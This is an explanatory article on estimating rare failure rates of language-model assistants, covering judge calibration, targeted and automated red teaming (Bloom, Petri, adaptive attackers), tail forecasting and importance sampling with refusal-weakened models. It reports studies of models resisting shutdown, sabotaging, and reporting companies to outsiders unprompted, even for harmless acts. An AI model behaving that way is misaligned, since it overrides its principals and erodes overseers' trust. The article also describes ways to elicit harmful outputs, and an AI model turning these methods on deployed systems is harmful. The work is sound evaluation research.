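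Repeating the same prompt has a similar drawback. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) had each model answer about 225 prompts 100 times each at temperature zero. This is a good way to learn how often each prompt fails, and the failure rates varied substantially between prompts. But the roughly 22,500 answers from each model cover only about 225 prompts, and Miller warns against treating repeated answers as independent questions.

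The shop's insults all occur among the 1 in 500 replies that go to an angry customer late in a long conversation. If the staff generate one reply to each of 2,000 conversations, they have a 3.9% chance of seeing an insult. If they generate 100 replies to each of 20 conversations, the chance drops to 2.5%, because they probably won't have picked a conversation with an angry customer.

Even the 299 replies may mislead the staff if they all come from one angry conversation. The assistant might insult a tenth of angry customers, such as those who mention a lawyer, in 1 of 10 replies and never insult the rest. The average would still be 1 insult in 100 replies, but a tester who picked one angry conversation would have a 90% chance of picking one that never produces an insult, however many times the assistant answers it. The staff should therefore spread their tests over many angry conversations.

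Failures can also share a cause or cluster in time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that requests may share a user, incident, stored data or server route. If one faulty cache causes all the shop's leaks in a single afternoon, 2,000 clean replies from the previous day are no evidence about that afternoon. Zhao advises developers to record where conversations begin and end, the order of messages, and which parts of the service handled them, so they can later check for such links.

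### Replies, conversations and customers

Suppose the shop's conversations average five replies each, and its customers average two conversations a month. A month with a million replies then has 200,000 conversations with 100,000 customers. If 20 different customers each receive one insult, the rate is 20 per million replies, 100 per million conversations and 200 per million customers. If four customers receive five insults each instead, the rate is still 20 per million replies but only 40 per million customers.

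The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per reply or per conversation. If the 2,000 clean replies come from 400 complete conversations, the limit is 1,500 per million replies but 7,500 per million conversations. Quoting the first figure for conversations would make the assistant look five times safer than the test showed.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an example from a test of how often an evaluation procedure reports a signal that isn't there. None of 20 components triggered a false report, so the exact upper limit on the false-report rate was 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each test regime gave no false reports in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and includes the 54-case count only as a description. This is cautious, because results for the same component may well be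 related.

Some published results can't be converted into a failure rate per response, which users would want to know because they receive individual responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Between 4 and 20 could have been harmful, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of responses.

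A careful claim about a failure rate uses a unit chosen in advance. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company will accept a support assistant only if the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5%. The company would not accept an assistant with an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, although its true rate may be low enough. Meeting the 2.5% limit would take about 120 billing conversations with no serious failures, and meeting a limit of 20 per million would take 150,000.

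### An imperfect judge

So far the staff have read every reply themselves, and nobody will do that for 150,000 replies. Suppose the shop uses a judge with a recall of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of true insults, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies. In a million replies it flags 19 of the 20 insults and about 1,000 harmless replies. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that really are insults, is

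19 / (19 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%

The judge is right about 99.9% of all replies, which sounds impressive until one notices that a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.998% of them. For incomplete answers, the same error rates would give 19,000 true flags and 980 false ones, a precision of 95%. Precision depends on how common the failure is as well as on the judge:

| False positive rate | False flags per million replies | Precision for insults | Precision for leaks |
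|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% | 16% |

Low recall causes the opposite problem, because an absence of flags looks reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges of agents that carry out transactions for real customers, and found that the judges caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one case the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This is slightly too strong if the recall per reply is known. With a recall of 0.2, no flags in 2,000 replies would still limit the failure rate to at most 7,500 per million (3/n divided by the recall). But the paper measured recall per kind of defect, and it acknowledges that a proper correction needs recall per turn of the conversation.

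### Correcting the count

A judge's flags come from two sources. If q is the share of replies that it flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, then

q = rp + f(1 − p)

and solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, assuming that r is greater than f, meaning the judge does better than guessing. The shop's judge flags 0.1019% of replies. Subtracting the 0.1% false-flag rate and dividing by 0.949 gives 20 per million, the true rate.

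The estimate is correct only because the staff know f exactly. If they believed f was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, the formula would give 125 insults per million instead of the true 20. If they believed it was 0.11%, the formula would give −85. A mistake about recall matters much less. If they believed recall was 90% when it was really 95%, the estimate would rise only from 20 to 21.

The staff can estimate f by having people label harmless replies and counting how many the judge flags. To estimate it to within 10 per million, half the insult rate, they would need about 38 million labelled replies, or more than three years of traffic. Published calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a model's labels for 65,704 pairs of review comments and estimated the false positive rate from 94 pairs, 3 of which the model had wrongly flagged.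 If the shop checked 94 harmless replies, it would most likely find no false flags, set f to zero, and report more than 1,000 insults per million.

The correction works well for common outcomes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. It removed most of the judge's bias, and the 95% intervals, which allow for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration data, contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. The paper also compared using a limited number of human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to grade replies directly. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half of the answers are good, and it disappears when nearly all are good or nearly all are bad. By the paper's formula, the shop's judge loses its advantage once the failure rate falls below about 1 in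 850, and insults are far rarer than that.

Choosing a judge with a higher r − f, the usual measure, doesn't solve this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking this measure, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, before trusting a corrected estimate. The shop's judge scores 0.949, but at 20 insults per million the estimate is still very sensitive to errors in f.

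Fiedler also shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. In a test with biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same calibration for two models could reverse the result, making the better model appear worse with high apparent confidence. The shop's old calibration may therefore fail after an update. If a new version of the assistant jokes more and the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, the corrected insult rate will rise from 20 to about 125 per million, even though the true rate has not changed.

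### When people have to read the flags

The formula is accurate enough for incomplete answers, because they occur in 2% of replies and an error of 0.01 percentage points in f hardly changes the estimate. Human confirmation is necessary when the uncertainty in the false positive rate is as large as the failure rate, as it is for the shop's insults and even more so for its leaks.

Reading the flagged replies removes f from the calculation. If the staff read all 1,019 and confirm 19 insults, they can estimate the total by dividing 19 by the recall, 0.95, which gives 20. A rough figure for the recall is enough. If the judge catches 19 of 20 known insults in a test, the exact interval for its recall is 75% to 99.9%, which puts the monthly total between 19 and about 25.

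A month's flags take 17 hours to read at a minute each. A second, more careful check could discard many of them first, and weighted sampling of the logs could reduce the reading further. Reading the flags from a test before release takes much less time. The staff need 150,000 replies for a 95% chance of including an insult, and those replies would produce about 150 false flags, which one person could read in an afternoon.

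## How do testers search for one particular failure?

Finding an insult in ordinary traffic takes about 150,000 replies because nearly all of them go to customers whom the assistant would never insult. A targeted search makes the risky conditions common. Testers define the failure, list conditions that might produce it, write test conversations for those conditions, and have the application answer each one several times. A judge labels the replies, and people check the ones it flags. Testers then reduce each confirmed failure, or hit, to its simplest form and keep it as a test for later versions.

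### Defining the failure

The shop's staff first have to agree on what an insult is. Suppose they settle on "a reply that belittles the customer as a person" and try this wording on replies they expect to argue about:

| Reply | Insult? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the customer an idiot | Yes | Plain name-calling |
| Suggests that the customer ask an adult to read out the instructions | Yes | Mocks the customer without a rude word |
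| "As I have already explained twice, your parcel has left the warehouse." | No | Curt, but about the parcel |
| Agrees that the courier was stupid | No | Aimed at someone else |
| Mocks the customer, who had asked for a comic roast | No | The customer requested it |

The near misses in the last three rows are examples of what the judge should not flag. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), a paper on search methods, checked for loose definitions by running the judge for each behaviour on conversations generated for other behaviours. Most of the judges flagged little, but the one for reinforcing delusions flagged too much, probably because its criteria were vague. The shop could likewise run its insult judge on a batch of incomplete answers. The paper's judge also gives a lower score when the test conversation directly tells the model to misbehave, for the same reason that the shop excludes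 the roast.

### Choosing the conditions

The staff then list what might make an insult more likely: the subject, the language, the customer's mood, the length of the conversation, the retrieved text (a rude product review, for example) and the state of the tools, such as an order lookup that keeps failing. They can't test every combination. Six conditions with three values each make 729 combinations. At 300 replies per combination, testing them all would take 218,700 replies, more than random sampling does.

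The testers start with the two conditions they suspect most, mood and length, and keep the other conditions ordinary. They write 100 scenarios for each of the four combinations of mood and length, and generate three replies to each scenario.

Testing 100 scenarios with three replies each can catch a rare failure almost as reliably as testing 300 scenarios with one reply each, and it begins to show which scenarios fail repeatedly. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of angry customers late in a long conversation can trigger an insult, which appears in 1 of 10 replies to them. A test of 300 scenarios with one reply each would miss the problem 5% of the time, 100 scenarios with three replies each 6%, and 30 scenarios with ten replies each 13%.

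### Two rounds of tests for insults

The judge flags four of the 1,200 replies. The staff read all four and discard one, in which the assistant had only agreed that a courier was stupid. The confirmed insults are:

| Customer | First reply | Tenth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Angry | 0 of 300 | 3 of 300 |

A random sample of 1,200 replies from ordinary traffic would have had only a 2.4% chance of containing an insult. Three of the judge's four flags were right here, compared with about 2% of its flags on ordinary traffic.

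All three insulted customers had threatened to call a lawyer, and two were complaining about a late parcel. Either could be a coincidence in so few cases. In the second round, the staff therefore keep the angry customer and the tenth reply, and vary the threat and the subject:

| Angry customer, tenth reply | Late parcel | Other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a lawyer | 31 of 300 | 28 of 300 |
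| Does not mention a lawyer | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The threat, not the parcel, affects how often the failure occurs. After 2,400 test replies, the staff can deliberately produce the failure in about 1 of 10 replies, compared with 1 of 50,000 in normal use.

### From a hit to a regression test

Each hit still contains a lot of irrelevant material, including nine earlier exchanges, an order record and some help pages. The staff delete one piece at a time and check whether the insults continue. Only 1 reply in 10 is an insult, so they need 29 clean replies to a shortened conversation to be fairly sure the deletion made a difference.

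Suppose the help pages, the order record and most of the messages don't matter, but one earlier curt reply from the assistant does. The staff can cut the test to a complaint, a curt reply and a threat to call a lawyer. The length of the conversation mattered only because it gave the assistant time to become curt, so the staff now know what to fix.

They keep the short conversation as a regression test, which a developer reruns on every new version to check that an old fault has not returned. One run is not enough, since the faulty assistant would pass it nine times in ten. It would pass 50 runs in a row only 0.5% of the time, but an assistant with a partial fix that cut the failure rate to 1 in 100 would do so 61% of the time. The number of runs should therefore depend on the failure rate that the shop wants to rule out.

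The staff should also keep several rewordings of the test, in case a fix works only for the exact words. They should keep some near misses too, meaning similar messages that the assistant should answer normally. For example, an angry customer who mentions a lawyer should still get a polite and useful answer, but a clumsy fix might make the assistant refuse to talk to such customers.

### Models that write the tests

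The shop's first round alone needed 400 scenarios, which is a lot to write by hand. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, used to depend on people to write the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 such attacks from Anthropic's early work. In automated red teaming, one model writes the test conversations for another.

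The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). A model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a classifier labelled 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. Many of the questions were innocent. When asked what advice it would give to someone travelling back in time, the chatbot called the user an idiot for asking an AI.

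The researchers then trained the question writer to provoke more offensive answers. The most aggressive version succeeded over 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept exploiting one weakness. A count of hits can therefore exaggerate how many different failures a search has found. To see the different kinds of failure, Perez and colleagues sorted the questions behind the original 18,444 hits into 100 groups of similar wording. Inspecting these groups suggested specific repairs.

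They also had the two models hold conversations of up to eight messages. When the question writer was trying to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and offensive replies led to more offensive replies. The shop's insult after a curt reply is a milder example of this.

### Bloom and Petri

Newer systems automate more of the search. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from Anthropic that starts from a written definition of one behaviour. A model works out what the definition covers, invents scenarios, and plays the user and any tools in each one, adapting to the tested model's replies. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score at least 7.

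The team tested 16 models for four behaviours: validating delusions, carrying out secret sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when acting as a neutral judge. Bloom generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. The whole suite took a few days to design and generate.

To check whether Bloom could detect a behaviour, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten known quirks, such as flattery. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the altered one.

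The team also scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean it ranked the conversations in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next, at 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave them an advantage. Forty conversations are enough to show that a judge broadly agrees with people, but far too few to measure a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, so the staff still have to read the hits.

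The team ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, but those in the middle could pass on one run and fail on another, so a single result from one of them is weak evidence.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a companion tool for broader exploration. A person writes a short instruction for each scenario, and an auditor model acts it out. The auditor can take back messages and try another approach. A judge then scores the conversation on 36 scales. The first release came with 111 instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models.

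One of Petri's case studies proceeded the same way as the shop's second round. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, had reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers read one model's conversations, identified four conditions that might explain this, and varied them across several models. Models were more likely to report when they worked autonomously and when the company's leaders were implicated. Dramatic hints in the documents had a measurable effect on only two models. Some models also reported companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, though less often.

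*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to an independent nonprofit and released a third version. According to Anthropic, this version incorporates Bloom, and an add-on called Dish runs tests with a model's real standing instructions and surrounding software. That matters to the shop because its customers use the whole application. Bloom alone simulates tool replies, so it could show how the assistant reacts to a failed order lookup but not whether the shop's lookup fails.

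### What a hit proves

A confirmed hit proves that the application can produce the failure under the test conditions, but it does not show how often the failure occurs in use. The shop's first round had 3 insults in 1,200 replies, or 2,500 per million, which is 125 times the true rate. The second round had 59 in 1,200, or about 49,000 per million. Both rates are correct for their tests, but they depend on how many angry customers the staff chose to include.

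Published scores have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that its absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could bring out a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". It recommends using the scores mainly for comparisons. The shop could turn its test results into a rate because it knows what share of its replies go to angry customers late in long conversations. When testers don't know such shares, or have seen no failures, they need other ways to estimate how likely a failure is.

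A high score may not even show how readily a model fails within the test. Skapars and Manino compared ordinary replies with replies they had steered towards a behaviour. In tests for political bias, the ordinary replies of two small models had almost the same average score, 28% and 27% of the maximum, but matching the score of one steered reply took 63 ordinary replies per scenario from one model and 491 from the other.

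Some hits also depend on inputs that no customer would send. Certain adversarial methods search for strings of characters that make a model act against its training, and these strings often look like gibberish. Such a hit matters to a shop that expects attackers, but it provides little evidence of how the model would respond to angry customers.

### What an empty search proves

If a search finds nothing, the application may be safe or the search may be weak. Skapars and Manino provide the best evidence on this. Their method uses earlier scores to revise the test messages, and steers the model's replies towards the behaviour while avoiding words the model would be very unlikely to choose. With an equal computing budget, it produced higher average scores than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours.

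The stronger search also changed the comparison between models. Under plain Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on reinforcing delusions, encouraging self-harm and giving dangerous medical advice, but under the stronger search the two looked equally unsafe. These models are much smaller than those behind most commercial assistants. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which a company using another company's model may not get. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a low score from a single search.

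The choice of model to play the user also matters. One quirk in the Bloom study was a habit of becoming more and more cheerful. The altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but by about 6 points when other models did.

Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic compared messages written by Petri's auditor with real user messages and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message, so a simulated furious customer may not sound much like a real one. For Petri's second version, Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added a filter that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. In some of the more realistic scenarios,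 however, the opportunity to misbehave was so well hidden that models missed it, which also lowers the number of hits.

A search that finds no failures supports only a narrow claim. Perez and colleagues had their chatbot answer questions that asked for a home address. Only one reply contained an address, "1234 main street", which looked made up, and they concluded that the risk of giving out valid addresses was low. If the test had 100,000 questions, as their phone number test did, the rule of three puts the rate of real addresses below 30 per million for questions of that kind. This bound also assumes that the text pattern they used to spot addresses would have caught a real one.

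The shop can test its search by planting a failure, as Gupta and colleagues did with their quirks. The staff could instruct a copy of the assistant to insult some customers who mention a lawyer, then see whether a colleague who hasn't been told can find the problem. If the colleague can't, then finding no problem in the real assistant is little evidence that it has none.

### Failures that testers did not think of

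Critics object that targeted searches find only what testers already had in mind, and there is some evidence for this. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, is built around six causes of failure that reviewers had identified in real use. Only 47.5% of other problem conversations from live use matched any of the six. However, the benchmark does not aim to cover every failure, and some of the unmatched failures were of a different type.

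Models can widen the search somewhat. In the study by Perez and colleagues, 37 of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies did not appear in an earlier dataset of paid workers' attempts to provoke chatbots. But Anthropic found that the models it used in Petri were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and much better at varying a person's idea.

Testers can also use the target model's replies to improve the search. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write messages that made a target model fail, rewarding it for each success. With a few thousand queries per target, the small model made targets retract correct answers 45% of the time on average, forget a user's stated preferences 19% of the time, and produce harmful text 77% of the time. These averages use the better of two versions of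 the method for each target.

For the first of these tasks, the researchers also tried a fixed set of tests from February 2024. Four newer models failed at most 1.4% of these tests, but they failed 21% to 52% of the time under the adaptive search. Similarly, a shop's assistant that passes all its old regression tests may still fail often under an adaptive search. On forgotten preferences, however, fixed tests caused more failures than the adaptive search in three of the five models.

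The adaptive search tended to repeat one successful pattern, like the question writer that kept returning to "invisible". Huang and colleagues got more variety by training several searchers on different examples. The shop could similarly run separate searches for each language or subject, so that it doesn't spend the whole budget on one easily found weakness.

Adaptive search finds new routes to a failure that someone has already defined, but it will not report a failure that the judge has no instructions to recognise. Petri covers a little more, because one of its scales includes anything that might be concerning and people read the highest-scoring conversations. But a person still has to write the scenarios, and real customers raise subjects and show moods that nobody at the shop would have put in a grid. That is a good reason to draw some tests from real traffic.

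## Can the rate of a failure be estimated before it is seen?

If the staff draw 2,000 replies from real traffic and find no insult, the rule of three gives them an upper limit on the insult rate but not an estimate. To estimate the rate, they need more from each test than a pass or fail. They can measure how likely each query is to produce the failure, even if it didn't do so in the test. Or they can make failures more common in testing and then correct the estimate for the increase.

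### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's response to it contains the failure. If the same message gets an insulting reply in 3 of 1,000 attempts, its elicitation probability is about 0.003. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all queries users send.

The average can be low because the inputs that cause the failure are rare, or because ordinary inputs cause it only rarely. In the shop, 1 reply in 5,000 goes to an angry customer who mentions a lawyer late in a long conversation. These conversations have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10 and all others have zero, so the insult rate is 1 in 50,000. A rival shop might have the same rate because every conversation has an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000.

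The difference matters for both testing and repairs. If the rival's staff repeated one polite question 150,000 times, they would have a 95% chance of seeing an insult, while the shop's staff could repeat it forever without seeing one. The shop can change how its assistant handles legal threats, but the same change would not help the rival.

### 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much rare outputs can add to a model's risk. Its researchers tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email, without trying to bypass the training. For each request, they collected one "greedy" answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

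| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B could reach 74.0% even if it rarely gave harmful answers, because a request with an elicitation probability of only 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000. For the same reason, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 refusals would put 63% of the requests on the list even if no answer were harmful. The real judge was probably more accurate. If its mistakes were spread evenly, Olmo's 17.9% limits them to about 2 in 100,000, and most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B would be genuine, assuming the judge was as reliable on Llama's answers as on Olmo's.

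Small changes in wording could also make a rare output common. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For one rewording of that request, it was 28%.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities of a small test set to predict the highest ones in a much larger set. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

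ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share of the queries scored at least as high as each. This share is the survival probability S. In a test of 1,000 queries, it is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares:

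log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this family, and support the assumption with an analogy to the way models improve in training.

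Let Q(n) be the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints the last step with log n − b instead of log n + b, which does not follow from the line before it. A small example confirms the sign error. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 0.001. The scores are −2.22 and −1.93, and the line through them has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For n = 1,000, the formula gives the correct value of 0.001 with the plus sign, but 0.97 with the minus sign.

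In this example, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.75. The highest elicitation probability should therefore rise from the observed 0.001 to about 0.006 among 10,000 queries and 0.02, or 1 failure in 50 attempts, among 100,000.

The fitted tail can also predict the share of queries whose chance of failure will exceed some threshold, such as 50%. It can predict the chance of at least one failure in n replies as well, using the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query.

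### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to extract instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents, with 100,000 questions for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. They compared the results with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

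The method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal forecast. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts matter for safety because they are falsely reassuring.

A forecast that was off by a factor of 50 would be useless to the shop, which could not tell 20 insults a month from 1,000. But most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because a developer can compute it in a single step from the model's token probabilities. These probabilities can be tiny, as low as 10⁻⁴⁰ in the paper's charts. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 questions and counted any answer that contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, though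 these forecasts extended to at most 10,000 questions.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary applications, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions under each. Some choices would have given the assistant more power or kept it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecasts. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can reply freely.

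None of the forecasts covered more than three powers of ten, because checking a forecast requires a real sample of the larger size. The researchers expect the line to continue to millions or billions of queries, but they have not tested this.

### A cluster that the sample missed

If the shop's staff apply the method to 1,000 random conversations, there is an 82% chance that none includes an angry customer who mentions a lawyer. In that case every elicitation probability is zero, so the scores are undefined and the staff cannot fit a line.

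With a slightly more realistic assistant, the staff would get a forecast, but it would be far too low, which is worse than getting none. Suppose that ordinary conversations have tiny elicitation probabilities, with the top 1 in 100 at 1 in 10 million and the top 1 in 1,000 at 1 in a million. The line then predicts a maximum probability of about 1 in 6,000 among a million replies, but 200 of those replies have a probability of 1 in 10.

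*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses this weakness mathematically. The method is typically biased towards forecasts that are too high, which is the safer direction and fits the results of Jones and colleagues. But if the test set misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate, the bias can reverse and make the forecast too low. The paper proposes further training to make a model's failures easier to forecast. This training greatly reduced forecast errors in a password game and a simple simulated world, but both experiments were proofs of concept.

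More conversations would help, but the staff would need 15,000 to be 95% sure of including one with a legal threat, and 29 replies to each to be fairly sure of getting an insult in response to that one. That makes 435,000 replies, nearly three times as many as they need to see an insult in ordinary traffic. Testers can reduce the number of replies by stopping early on queries that look safe, or by reading the probabilities directly from the model.

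### Borrowing replies from an unsafe model

When the query is known and the failure is a rare output, testers can study a second model that fails often. Importance sampling draws replies from this altered model and gives each failure a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate for k replies is

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

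where h is 1 if the judge finds a failure in the reply xᵢ and 0 if not, p is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and q is the altered model's.

Suppose that the rival's assistant, in answer to one particular complaint, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an insult, and that it knows only two. The staff draw 500 replies from an altered version that is much ruder:

| Reply | Original probability | Altered probability | Expected number in 500 | Weight of each | Total weight |
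|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Insult B | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.79 | 395 | not counted | 0 |

Dividing the total weight of 0.05 by 500 gives 0.0001, the true value. If the staff had drawn 500 replies from the original assistant, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no insult.

The altered model has to produce every kind of failure reasonably often. If it used insult B only once in 5,000 replies, about 90% of samples would miss it and give an estimate near 0.00008. Most of the others would include it once, with a weight of 0.1, and give about 0.00028. The estimates would still average out to the true rate, but a single test would hardly ever give that rate.

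*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* made its altered models by changing activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. The researchers compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests and partly removed the difference, which weakened the model's tendency to refuse. They could also blend the altered model with the original at each token, or let the altered model write only the beginning of a reply. An automatic search chose the combination of these methods.

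The method's estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. However, they checked the estimates against 10,000 direct replies per request, in which a failure with that probability appears only once on average. The check is therefore least reliable for the rarest failures, where the method would be most valuable. One published estimate, 5 × 10⁻¹², is too small for anyone to check by direct sampling.

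The study also used estimates from a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the larger group had the same original as some in the smaller group. The result is therefore weak evidence that the predictions would be reliable for requests on new subjects.

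In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extend the trend to the unaltered model. On one small model, Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling. They judged the method by how well it identified harmful requests that the model would sometimes answer, not by how accurately it estimated failure rates. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling took all its replies from the fully altered model, without the blending and tuning described above.

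Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) draw on methods from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They combine samples whose bias ranges from mild to strong. To produce each sample, they repeatedly cut a text at some point, regenerate the rest, and accept or reject the change according to a score. So far they have tried this only on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something hard to read.

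### Failures that gather in a few inputs

The same reweighting works for inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The models they tested got nearly everything right, and the few mistakes were concentrated in a small number of versions. On one template, 86% of the mistakes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. In those cases, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. On other templates, a single value accounted for 82% of the mistakes by gpt-oss-20b and 81% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

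To find such values automatically, the researchers started with all values equally likely and ran a batch of problems. After each batch, they made the values that had appeared in mistakes more likely in the next one. They then weighted each mistake by how often that version of the problem would have come up in an even sample. For one combination of model and template, even sampling would have needed 156 times as many answers to reach the same precision. The method also distinguished two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on a template, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

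Each of these answers was a majority vote over several attempts, which removes chance errors and leaves systematic ones. When the number of votes rose from 4 to 16, the saving in one case grew from 3.7 times to 16.4 times. An application that sends its first attempt to the customer would probably benefit less. The search also needs some initial failures to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few observed failures.

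The shop can do the same calculation by hand with its targeted tests. In the second round, angry customers who mentioned a lawyer accounted for half of the 1,200 replies and all 59 insults. In real traffic they receive only 1 reply in 5,000. Each insult therefore has a weight of 0.0002/0.5, or 0.0004, and the estimated rate is

59 × 0.0004 / 1,200 ≈ 0.0000197

or 19.7 per million, very close to the true 20. The staff need no access to the model's internals for this, but they do need to know how common legal threats are.

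### Multiplying conditional probabilities

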